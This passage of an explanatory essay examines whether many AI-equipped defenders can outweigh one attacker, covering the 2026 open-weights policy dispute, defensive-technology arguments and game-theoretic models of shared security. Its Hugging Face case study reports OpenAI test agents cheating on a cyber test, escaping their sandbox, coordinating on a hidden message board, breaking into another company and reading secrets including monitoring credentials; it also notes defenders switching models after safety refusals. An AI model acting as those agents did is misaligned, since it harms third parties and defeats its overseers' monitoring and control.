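# How many AI defenders could work together against one capable attacker

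## The claim that many AI defenders can outweigh one attacker

AI systems that find software flaws, watch networks and screen for unusual illness are becoming cheap enough for hospitals, banks, software projects and governments to run for their own protection. Some people hopefully conclude that if thousands of organizations have capable AI, their combined effort should outweigh that of any single attacker who has it too. In this argument, a defender is an organization, or an AI system working for it, that protects its own systems or people from attack, such as a hospital whose security team keeps intruders out of patient records. An attacker is a person, group, state or AI system that plans as one and can strike many defenders, such as a ransomware gang that locks the files of one clinic after another.

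### The dispute of July 2026

The argument became a political dispute in the summer of 2026. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), had nearly matched the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that the Trump administration was weighing a response that included sanctions on Chinese labs over alleged theft of American research. On July 24 a coalition of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging Washington not to restrict open models. Microsoft coordinated the letter, and the programmer Simon Willison reported 235 signatories by August 2 in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Meta signed, as did OpenAI after a delay, but Anthropic did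 not.

Most of the letter is about competition and growth, and its security argument is short. Microsoft and its co-signers argue that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength to detect attacks, rehearse them and respond. Open models give that strength to many teams, who can then find and fix flaws. Closed models concentrate it in a few companies, each of which becomes a single point of failure. For example, if every hospital in a region rents the same model from the same supplier, one breach at the supplier exposes them all. The signers concede that open models have a real drawback, because nobody can recall a model's weights after release and modified copies are hard to trace.

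The best evidence for this claim comes from ordinary software repair. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, such as a browser bug that lets a malicious page run its own code on the visitor's computer. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Mozilla used Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser and then patched them, as the security technologist Bruce Schneier recounts in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026). One team's work therefore protects every Firefox user who updates, even against attackers who had already found one of those flaws and were saving it for later.

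Anthropic had given Mythos only to a select group of companies. Schneier points out that the UK's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, comparably capable, and that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. If that is right, holding back one model mostly inconveniences the small software projects that would have used it to check their own code, since a determined attacker can use other models. But Schneier also thinks finding and exploiting a flaw is easier than finding and fixing one. Many systems cannot be patched, and many others are never patched even though they could be.

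Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on July 27. He denied wanting a ban on open-weight models, called those without dangerous capabilities a public good, and accepted much of the letter's argument about competition and customer control. But he rejected the assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite "at least as likely" and gave biology as an example. A sufficiently capable model, he said, might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case, for which he cited Operation Warp Speed, the American crash program for Covid-19 vaccines.

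Amodei's January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, gives a fuller version of this argument in two parts. The first is that AI can add attackers. Today the people with the skill to release a plague tend to have careers, stable lives and no wish to do it, while those who might want to do it lack the skill. A model that walks an unskilled person through the process removes that barrier. This complicates the picture of many defenders facing one attacker, because broad access also increases the number of possible attackers, and only one has to succeed. The second part is that defense is slower than attack. A pathogen spreads by itself, but detection, vaccination and treatment have to be organized across huge numbers of people, and much of the damage happens before that is done.

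The two sides are partly talking about different things. The letter's sentence about comparable models concerns cyberattacks, but Amodei's reply was about biological viruses. In his January essay, he had been more hopeful about cyberattacks, where he thought defense might keep up given enough investment. The two fields differ in their offense–defense balance, which is the cost of a successful attack compared with the cost of preventing it. If a $30 lock stops every burglar who doesn't own a $3,000 drill, the balance favors the householder. Software defenders can copy a finished patch to millions of machines almost for free, while a finished vaccine still has to be given to millions of people.

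Both sides also have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many of the signatories build on open ones or sell the hardware that runs them. Amodei would settle the question by testing all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Such tests could show whether a model can guide someone through making a weapon, but not whether a thousand hospitals with the same model would use it in time, or whether any of them would tell the others what they had found.

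### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has made the most developed case for relying on many defenders. He calls his approach d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposes speeding up technologies that make protection easier without handing more power to a central authority. He thinks each goal depends on the other. If attack is easy, a decentralized society either lives with a constant risk of catastrophe or comes under a protector who never gives up power. Relying on a central authority for defense is also risky, because its mistakes affect everyone. His example is the World Health Organization, which was slow to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

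Buterin quantifies part of this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others; in one of its endings, a superhuman AI wipes out humanity with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are today. He estimates that, against an airborne disease, filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps might cut transmission by a factor of 4, tests that prompt infected people to stay home immediately by a factor of 3, and a mild boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. By the usual textbook estimate, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Dividing that by 18 gives one or less, the level at which an outbreak stops growing.

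This is a partial answer to Amodei. A filter already in the wall works before anyone knows there is an outbreak, so it doesn't depend on a fast response. The factor of 3, however, depends on people believing the test and staying home. If enough of them ignore it that the factor falls to 1.5, the total drops from 18 to 9 and measles spreads again. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down all the wolves, but someone has to pay for the filters, and the owners of the many buildings that need them have not yet agreed on a budget.

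Buterin is even more optimistic about software. He expects that developers will eventually run AI bug-finders on their code before releasing it, which would leave attackers little to find. Until then, a bug-finder that only the attacker has would be dangerous, so he wants capabilities to spread. He thinks defense becomes hopeless when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. He admits that he is more hopeful than most cybersecurity experts and calls his arguments speculative.

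His hope also depends on three conditions. The attacker must not already control the local authorities that run physical security, be able to hack all the separate defenses and switch them off at once, or dominate the flow of information so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves. The first two conditions are reasons to keep defenders independent of one another. But independence makes it harder to share information, because a city that runs its own sensors on its own software, under its own command, has no automatic way to learn what the next city's sensors have detected.

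### Attackers first, defenders later

A third position is mainly about timing. In *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a short expert consultation published by the US National Academies in June, Nadya Bliss, Paul England and Giovanni Vigna expect AI to favor attackers in the near term. AI can reduce the steps and time needed to find a flaw, write code to exploit it and compose a convincing fraudulent email. Bliss said in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026) that it used to take a sophisticated attacker to launch a sophisticated attack.

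Defensive work is harder to speed up. Defenders have to check whether alerts are real, install patches without breaking machines that depend on the old software, and coordinate with other teams. They also have to protect every system all the time, because an attacker can succeed with a single flaw.

Later, the advantage could shift to the defenders. In a continuous defense, AI systems would search for flaws, patch them, watch for intruders and respond, all working from one up-to-date picture of the organization's systems. A bank, for example, can give its own AI the source code, the network map and years of logs, while an outsider has to work those out from partial information. The National Academies consultation calls this a potential structural advantage that attackers would find hard to copy.

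England told Molly Galvin, for the news release *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), that the central task is to shorten the interval between the two periods. No one knows how long that interval will be. The authors note that the field has no widely accepted way to measure how well AI attacks or defends, so "attackers first" rests on the judgment of three well-placed experts rather than on measurement.

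The National Academies consultation partly supports both sides of the July dispute. Like Amodei, it treats restrictions on access to the strongest models as a way to buy time. It also expects those restrictions to become less effective as capabilities spread around the world, and concludes that long-term security depends more on resilience, which supports the letter's position. But it expects the benefits to require "new incentives and coordination mechanisms", a condition the letter leaves out.

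They draw on the early internet, when companies rushed to connect their computers and security fell behind. It took major break-ins to prompt better software practices, reporting rules and cyber insurance. Two Washington think tanks have reached similarly conditional conclusions. CNAS (2025) warned that AI could give attackers a decisive advantage if the government did not intervene. The central thesis of CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* depends on "sufficient coordination and action".

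### Having the tools and using them together

All of these arguments are more about who will have the tools than how the owners would use them together. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes, in a long list of features of cyber conflict, that advantage comes from using capabilities, not from possessing them. That is almost a truism for a single organization, but when many organizations are involved, using their capabilities together is most of the problem.

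A ransomware gang that breaks into one hospital through a flaw in its appointment software learns that the method works and can try it on another hospital the same night. The first hospital's security team also learns something valuable, but lawyers' concerns about patient privacy and a budget that covers only one hospital make it harder to share. A clinic in another country is subject to different laws, and a bank that has seen the same intruder probably took it for a banking problem. Even the structural advantage that the National Academies consultation describes comes from an organization's view of its own systems, which doesn't extend to anyone else's. Fifty hospitals can therefore each understand their own systems very well without anyone seeing what the gang is doing across all of them.

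Having many defenders can make an attacker easier to detect. An intruder has to stay hidden at every step in every place it enters, so a single slip in one of fifty hospitals could reveal the whole campaign. The other forty-nine benefit only if they hear about it. That requires coordination infrastructure, meaning the channels, standards, laws and bodies through which separate defenders share what they know and act together. The combined value of their efforts also depends on the task, since one defender's discovery can sometimes help everyone, but a weak member can sometimes expose the whole group.

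For the hospitals to turn that slip into protection, they have to complete five steps.

1. Notice. Someone, or some AI system, at one hospital sees that the appointment software is sending files to an unfamiliar address at three in the morning.
2. Recognize the events as one attack. A second hospital finds the same address in its own records. The address is an indicator, a piece of evidence by which others can recognize the same attack.
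3. Warn. The two hospitals get the indicator to the others, quickly and in a form that the others trust and can use.
4. Fix. The software's maker writes a patch, and every hospital that runs the software installs it.
5. Act. Somebody with the authority to do so shuts down the gang's server, disconnects infected machines or goes after the gang itself.

Better AI speeds up some of these steps more than others. A hospital can buy a better model to detect attacks, but it can't buy another hospital's willingness to share records or a court's permission to seize a server in a third country. A failure at one step can also waste good work at the others. If the warning never leaves the first two hospitals, even the best detection system in the country protects only those two. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which involved four organizations, is a recent case in which to look for these steps.

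Cybersecurity and public health are the natural places to look for evidence, because in both fields threats move between organizations that have separate owners and records, and each organization sees only its own cases. Both fields have also spent decades building bodies to collect scattered reports and pass on warnings, with successes and failures on record. One important difference is that a ransomware gang, unlike a germ, can read the warnings and switch to a new address the same afternoon.

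## One intrusion and four organizations: the Hugging Face case of July 2026

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could attack software. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company; they were looking for a way to cheat on the test. The attack also involved two other companies. JFrog makes Artifactory, a program that OpenAI ran on its own servers to supply the agents with software packages, and Modal rents out the cloud computers where the agents set up a base. Several of these companies had evidence of the attack, but OpenAI and Hugging Face didn't find out until July 20 that they were investigating the same thing.

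### What OpenAI had already seen

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, agents first wrote a file to the package server on April 20. On May 8 an agent tried to break into the server to reach the internet, and failed. On May 12 another agent left a note on the server asking whether anyone had a file it was missing. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board. In late May an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet despite being supposed to have no access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to the test and to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

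On July 4 the agents' traffic brought the server down. The next day responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it, so they took it offline and rebuilt it. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the July 5 response didn't know the board existed. OpenAI reported the vulnerability to JFrog on July 6, and the tests resumed on July 7. By July 8 the agents had made a new board and were back on the internet.

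So the knowledge failed to spread within a single company. The team that saw the board in May, the staff on call in June and the leaders of the July response all worked there, and neither privacy law nor competition kept them from sharing what they knew. Organizations can only share with each other what someone inside one of them has understood and thought worth sending.

### Two investigations of one attack

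The recorded campaign ran from July 9 to July 13. On July 9 the agents took over a program that one of Modal's customers was running, and from Saturday, July 11, they were inside Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face caught the intrusion early the following week and disclosed it publicly on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company could not tell which model the system used or who was behind the attack. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement.

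OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day, as a worried customer. It wanted to know whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. (Simon Willison, working from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, dates this message to July 16 in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026); OpenAI's later report has July 17.)

On July 19 a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged odd use of credentials on its internal systems. Responders began shutting down the test, though they had not yet seen any sign of a link to Hugging Face. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stashed in an outside storage account. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while cleaning up after the break-in on its own systems. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name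 of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. OpenAI announced its responsibility on July 21.

By July 20, the two companies had at least three kinds of matching indicator between them: the credentials, the server name and the storage account. Hugging Face had listed no indicators in its public notice. If it already had the server name on July 16 and had sent it privately to the large AI companies, OpenAI could have searched its own records and would probably have found the match a few days sooner. During those days, on July 19, the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, as Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. Some of those secrets were credentials for the monitoring tool.

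JFrog and Modal could see much less. OpenAI was running its own copy of Artifactory, so JFrog depended on OpenAI to tell it about the flaws, as JFrog explains in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026). The report JFrog received on July 6 described a hole in its software, but couldn't have included a warning about Hugging Face because the agents hadn't attacked it yet.

Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, said that the platform was not compromised and that a customer had left open an entry point that let anyone on the internet run code. A source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that the customer's system had ties to CyberGym, the project behind the test the agents were trying to pass. The intrusion may have looked to Modal like ordinary use of a customer's service for running code. The public learned of Modal's part from a Reuters report on July 28. *The runaway OpenAI models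 that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had named the company in its own account.

### AI on the defending side

Hugging Face used AI at two points in its defense. Its security software produces a stream of alerts, most of them harmless, and a language model sorts them. Hugging Face says this sorting exposed the intrusion, because several signals together pointed to a break-in.

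The team then had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 47 hours just to read it. Hugging Face used AI agents to work through the whole log. They reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials that the intruder had touched, extracted indicators and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours. The company estimates that it would usually have taken days, which is plausible given the reading time alone.

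The team's first attempt at this analysis failed because safety filters blocked its requests to commercial models running on their providers' servers. The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters can't distinguish someone cleaning up after an attack from someone planning one. The models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log to an outside provider.

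This happened shortly before the open letter of July 24 and is a very good example for the letter's side. A defender needed a strong model at short notice, closed models refused its requests, and an open one worked. Trusted access to closed models is another possible remedy. After the attack, OpenAI (2026) admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access program, which lets approved defenders use its models with fewer restrictions. If Hugging Face had been a member on July 13, it might not have needed GLM-5.2. Hugging Face says it isn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models, and it advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident.

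A hospital would find that advice harder to follow than Hugging Face, an AI company with the hardware and expert staff to run a large model. Before a break-in, most hospitals would need to find somebody to run the model for them or arrange access with a provider.

### The agents' message board

While the companies worked separately, the agents shared one message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that studied the agents' behavior, counts about 1,200 agents on the board between July 7 and 13. They ran in separate test environments and were supposed to work alone. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they exchanged some 70,000 messages and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging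 Face.

According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, an agent first extracted internal secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on July 11. By 05:04, 26 minutes later, credentials from those servers were on the board for every other agent to use. OpenAI and Hugging Face did not learn until July 20 that they held some of the same stolen credentials.

The board also let the agents divide the work. Some looked for flaws, some looked for credentials, and others coordinated. An agent that arrived late could start from what earlier ones had found. This took little skill at organizing. The agents needed only a shared place to write and no reason to withhold information, and they had no customers to reassure or lawyers to consult.

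The board was disorderly, though. One agent complained there that others had ignored its requests to pause and were blocking its work. When another hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, a third posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that the agents did not consistently distrust goals from their peers. Companies that wanted to match the board's speed would need to check what they received more carefully than the agents did.

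### Where the five steps broke down

The steps from the last section, from noticing an attack to acting on it, fared very differently.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, though perhaps not as quickly as it could have. Its investigators later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions, of which 7,677 took place on that first Saturday, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response. OpenAI noticed parts of the problem three times before the attack and each time took it for something smaller.

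The two companies did not realize until July 20 that they were investigating the same intrusion, and they found out by luck. No procedure called for them to compare indicators. OpenAI got in touch because it wanted some credentials cancelled, and if the agents had stored those credentials somewhere else, the companies might have kept investigating separately for some time.

The warnings were only partly effective. Hugging Face published its notice three days after the attack ended, which is fast, and the notice reached the one company that could explain the attack. But it included nothing that company could search for. The other affected parties waited longer to be warned. On July 28, fifteen days after the attack ended, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the attack, and said that it would continue to notify the services' owners.

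Fixing the flaws was the strongest part of the response. Hugging Face closed the holes the agents had used and rebuilt the affected machines. JFrog patched the flaws that OpenAI reported, which protected its cloud customers immediately, while customers who run their own copies had to install the update themselves. JFrog says OpenAI was on a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. But two days after OpenAI had reported the first flaw, the agents were back on the internet through a different flaw that nobody had known about.

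OpenAI acted quickly once it took its own alarm seriously. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders had begun to stop the test runs by 17:37. Before then, Hugging Face knew about the attack on its servers but could only remove the intruder and call the police. OpenAI could have switched the agents off, but it didn't know what they had done.

Cooperation between the companies did little to stop the attack. Hugging Face had ended the intrusion on its side before it knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI began shutting the agents down because of an alert on its own systems. Sharing information later helped the two companies learn what had happened and repair the damage more thoroughly. A third or fourth victim would have needed that information much earlier.

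### How far one case can be trusted

This is a single case, and in several ways an easy one. No human wanted to do harm. Adrien Carreira, an engineer at Hugging Face, pointed out that the agent issued destructive commands to the cloud systems only in a mode that simulates the result. The agents also left behind logs that a ransomware gang would try to delete. Hugging Face reconstructed the agents' actions from these logs, which were on a code sandbox the agents had used, according to the extract in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

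The attacking system also belonged to a known company that could shut it down, and the company came forward within a day of finding the link. The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, publicly said he believed there had been no malicious intent. Even on such good terms, the two companies took four days after the public notice to connect their investigations. It would probably have taken longer if the attacker had been hostile or if the victims had feared being sued by each other.

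OpenAI asked Redwood Research and METR, the other outside group, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. This leaves a gap in the record for the following week, which matters most for coordination. In that week Hugging Face published its notice, and OpenAI failed to recognize its own agents in it. Information about that week comes mainly from what the two companies have chosen to disclose. Their first accounts of how the agents got in differed substantially, and OpenAI's talk and report give dates a day apart for when it first wrote to Hugging Face.

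## How separate defensive efforts combine

Suppose a ransomware gang attacks 100 hospitals, and each hospital has a 99 percent chance of keeping it out. If those chances are independent, the chance that all 100 keep it out is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the gang has a 63 percent chance of getting into at least one. Now suppose each hospital has only an independent 5 percent chance of noticing the attack, but any hospital that notices can warn the others and protect them all. The chance that all 100 miss it is 0.95^100, or 0.6 percent, so there is a 99.4 percent chance that at least one notices.

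A group of 100 hospitals can be more likely to let a gang in somewhere than to miss it entirely, even if each hospital is good at blocking attacks and poor at detecting them. Keeping the gang out requires every hospital to block it, while detecting it requires only one to notice. The difference grows with the number of hospitals. With 200, the gang gets into at least one 87 percent of the time, while the chance that they all miss it is below 1 in 28,000.

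This arithmetic takes each hospital's effort as given. In practice hospitals decide how much to spend, and they look at what others are spending.

### Who pays for protection

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, modeled how much effort each party puts into protecting a shared system. Each party i chooses an effort xᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit. The system works with probability P(F(x)), where F combines everyone's efforts into one level of protection. P rises with that level, but at a diminishing rate. Party i gains vᵢ if the system works, so its expected payoff is vᵢP(F(x)) − cᵢxᵢ.

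Varian uses the defense of a city to illustrate three ways separate efforts can combine. In the total-effort case, the defense depends on the sum of the efforts, as when the strength of a wall depends on the work of all its builders. In the weakest-link case, it depends on the smallest effort, because the enemy climbs over the wall at its lowest point. In the best-shot case, it depends on the largest effort, because the city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

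As an example, suppose P = 1 − e^(−F) and each unit of effort costs 1. Hospital A gains 10 if the system works, and hospital B gains 5. Each adds effort until another unit would cost more than it brings in. A hospital that gains v therefore stops when protection reaches 1 − 1/v, so A wants 90 percent protection and B wants 80 percent.

If the two hospitals jointly fund a security team, their protection depends on their total effort. Whatever B pays, A adds only enough to reach 90 percent. B's money therefore saves A money without making B any safer, so B stops paying and benefits from the team that A funds, which is called free riding. Varian shows that the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost always pays for everything. The hospitals also get too little protection, because A ignores what the team is worth to B. Counting both hospitals' gains, the best level would be 93 percent.

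Weakest link applies if the hospitals share a network and an intruder who enters one reaches both. A gains nothing by being stronger than B, so it stops at B's 80 percent. Neither hospital free rides, because cutting its effort would lower its own protection, but the hospital that cares least sets the level for both. Both can also end up lower, at 50 percent, if each expects the other to stop there. Each of these outcomes is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither hospital can do better by changing only its own choice. Varian finds that it helps if the hospitals choose openly, one after the other, because the first can choose 80 percent and count on the other to match it.

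With more hospitals, that kind of trust becomes fragile. If each of 100 hospitals has a 1 percent chance of skimping, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will, in which case the others have spent their money for nothing. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) models parties that can choose between protection and self-insurance, such as backups, which limits their damage whatever anyone else does. The paper finds that in a large weakest-link group, the slightest rumor that one member may defect can lead everyone to rely on backups.

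In the best-shot case, the better of two detectors protects both hospitals, so only one hospital needs to buy. Varian expects the buyer to be the one that gains the most for its money, but in this example it could also be B. If B already has its 80 percent detector, A gets 10 × 0.8 = 8 by relying on B's warnings, but only 9 − 2.3 = 6.7 by buying its own 90 percent detector, so the pair can get stuck with the worse detector. When identical parties all choose at once, Grossklags and colleagues found no stable outcome with protection, since each party wants to buy if nobody else does and to free ride if somebody does. Side payments can settle who buys in a small group but are harder to arrange in a large one.

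Varian finds that when the parties' costs differ, a larger group is more reliable under total effort, because it is more likely to include someone who can do the work cheaply. The larger group is less reliable under weakest link, since it is also more likely to include someone for whom the work is expensive. When the parties are identical, adding more of them doesn't raise the amount of effort they make together, even though each newcomer makes extra protection more valuable to the group. For example, a thousand identical hospitals would together fund the same security team that one hospital would fund alone.

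The 99.4 percent figure may be too high, because a hospital that can count on 99 lookouts may stop watching. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) includes a two-party game in which either party's success protects both. If the costs are set so that a hospital expecting no help would choose a 50 percent chance of success, each of two hospitals chooses only a one-in-three chance. Together they succeed 56 percent of the time, only slightly more often than one hospital alone. When the same calculation is extended to 100 identical hospitals, each cuts its chance to about 3 percent, but the group still succeeds about 94 percent of the time. Free riding removes most of the potential effort in this example, but the larger group is still much safer than a single hospital.

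Better-informed defenders can free ride more. *Are Security Experts Useful?*, by Johnson, Grossklags and colleagues, compares naive parties, who pay for protection whenever their own expected loss exceeds the cost, with experts, who also consider what the others will do. Suppose one party's protection covers everyone, each party's possible loss is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and protection costs 0.1. Each naive party then pays 90 percent of the time, so a network of six goes unprotected one time in a million. If five of the six are instead experts who don't know the others' losses, each expert knows that the naive party will probably pay, so no expert pays and the network goes unprotected one time in ten. An AI adviser that correctly calculates how much each hospital can rely on its neighbors might have the same effect.

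### An attacker who chooses its target

Unlike the fixed threat assumed so far, an attacker also decides how hard to try. In Varian's short treatment, the outcome depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If the defender's ratio of cost to benefit is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking. For example, if each side has 100 at stake, a unit of defense costs 2 and a unit of attack costs 5, the attacker gives up. If AI cuts the cost of a unit of attack to 1, the same defender has to make its maximum effort.

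Grossklags and colleagues added a weakest-target game, in which the attacker chooses the least protected party, breaks in, and leaves the rest unharmed. A gang that will send spam from any machine it can easily break into behaves this way. B's weakness then protects A, because the gang attacks B instead, whereas in the weakest-link network it harms A.

If an attack on the weakest hospital always succeeds, no fixed set of protection levels is stable. Each hospital wants slightly better protection than the weakest one, which starts a race, and a hospital that finds the race too expensive would rather stop competing and accept the loss. The race can end if strong protection defeats the attack even at the weakest hospital, for example because every hospital can install a fix for the flaw. Full protection for all is then stable, provided it costs no more than insuring against the loss.

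James Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, argues that this kind of targeting leads each defender to spend too much on its own defenses, partly to send the attacker to somebody else, and too little on shared detection, which would help them all. He infers this by economic reasoning from a model of one defender and hasn't proved it for many defenders.

Attackers' limited budgets used to protect many people who had little protection of their own. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that most internet users go unharmed each year despite careless habits because someone who attacks a million people needs to make a profit on average. Knowing a dog's name may get an attacker into the occasional bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs more than those accounts are worth. The mass attacker therefore faces everyone's combined effort, even though a determined enemy could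 break into any one account. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that attacks requiring work on each victim are profitable only when a few people are visibly much richer than the rest.

AI reduces the work an attacker must do for each victim. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) warns that AI agents can efficiently attack niche and custom systems that attackers used to ignore because each took too much manual effort. For example, a small clinic with unusual software was safe partly because studying that software took more time than it was worth. If an agent can study it for a few dollars, the clinic could become the weakest target.

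### Layers of defense

This problem is usually called a weakest-link problem. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) points out that a defender's weakest-link problem is the attacker's best-shot problem, since one successful method is enough to get in. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a contest in which an AI system patched 61 percent of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code. That is a lot of useful work when measured by total effort, but it leaves 39 percent of the planted flaws open to an attacker who needs only one.

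Jaap-Henk Hoepman, in *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, objects that nobody designs a good security system as a chain. A house may have a burglar alarm as well as locks, so a thief who breaks the weakest lock still has to deal with the alarm. A company puts monitoring software behind its firewall and antivirus software on each computer, so an intruder has to get past all three.

The outer defenses of the 100 hospitals each fail 1 percent of the time. If every hospital also has an alarm that stops nine out of ten intruders who get through, the gang's chance of success at any one hospital drops to 0.1 percent. Its chance of succeeding at one or more hospitals drops from 63 percent to 9.5 percent.

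The calculation holds only if the alarm works independently of the lock. During the July intrusion, OpenAI's agents read stored secrets that included credentials for the monitoring tool, so a single break-in threatened the alarm as well. Layers also help less when the attacker comes in through a supplier the hospital already trusts. Bono cites attacks like the one on the software maker SolarWinds, in which compromising the supplier automatically compromises its customers. Better detection can limit what the attacker does next, but it cannot prevent the initial compromise.

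Hoepman's objection is therefore strongest inside one organization, which can plan its defensive layers and test whether they fail together, whereas nobody plans the layers of 100 hospitals, their suppliers and their insurers as a single system.

In one of his examples, a payment company that spots a cloned smart card can put the card's number on a blacklist and send the list to every card reader. The thief may succeed at one shop, but the discovery there protects all the others.

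### What sharing changes

Hospitals can do the same by sharing warnings. If each hospital has a 5 percent chance of noticing the gang and protects only itself, on average 5 of the 100 escape. With sharing, the same 100 detectors give every hospital a 99.4 percent chance of a warning. Sharing changes F from each party's own effort to something close to best shot, without requiring better technology.

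The figure holds only if the hospitals miss the attack independently and pass on what they notice. If all 100 use the same detector, they share its blind spots, and the chance of a warning drops to 5 percent. If only one in five passes on what it notices, for legal or commercial reasons, each contributes a 1 percent chance and the total falls to 63 percent.

The warnings also have to be accurate, because hospitals that pool their alarms pool the false ones too. If each hospital raises a false alarm on 2 percent of days, the group receives at least one on 87 percent of days. Before long, someone will mute the channel unless the hospitals have a way to check each warning before they disconnect anything.

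Finally, the warning has to arrive in time for other hospitals to act on it. If the gang attacks the hospitals one by one, the first to notice will on average be about the twentieth, so roughly 19 will already have been breached. If it attacks five a night and the warning takes a week to spread, another 35 are attacked before the warning reaches them. If it attacks all 100 at once, the warning can't help any of them keep the gang out, though it may still help them limit the damage. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were sharing stolen credentials within half an hour, so a warning system that takes days would have trouble with such an attacker.

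In Bono's model, even limited sharing can greatly reduce the attacker's advantage. The attacker can try N places, and the defender has a fixed capacity for analyzing signals that must cover all of them. At the start of the contest, the attacker's relative advantage is proportional to N/(1 + γ(N − 1)), where γ measures how much a signal from one place helps detection in the others, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With 100 places, this factor is 100 when γ = 0 and about 9 when γ = 0.1. When γ = 1, the factor is 1 regardless of the number of places.

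The formal result covers places within one organization, such as a company's email, laptops and cloud servers. Bono argues, but does not formally prove, that it extends to separate organizations. The result also depends on analysis being the bottleneck. If automated systems can examine each additional place with little extra effort, adding places no longer spreads the defense thinner, and sharing makes less of a difference. AI that reads logs could therefore solve part of the problem within each hospital, though not between hospitals.

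### When one hospital's safety depends on another's

Hospitals also have to decide whether to pay to secure their whole networks, which costs much more than sharing a warning. The standard analysis of this kind of decision began with airlines. In 1988 terrorists checked a bag containing a bomb onto a flight in Malta. Airlines carried it through Frankfurt to London and loaded it onto Pan Am flight 103, which exploded over Lockerbie. Pan Am didn't inspect bags transferred from other airlines, so screening its own passengers' bags more carefully wouldn't have caught the bomb.

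Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, modeled this as a two-party game, which can be applied to two linked hospitals. An unprotected hospital is attacked through its own systems with probability p and passes an attack on to its partner with probability q. An attack causes a loss of L, and a second one does no further damage. Protection costs c and stops attacks through the hospital's own systems, but not those that arrive from the partner.

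Take p = q = 0.2, L = 1000 and c = 180. The expected costs are:

| | B invests | B does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| A invests | A 180, B 180 | A 380, B 200 |
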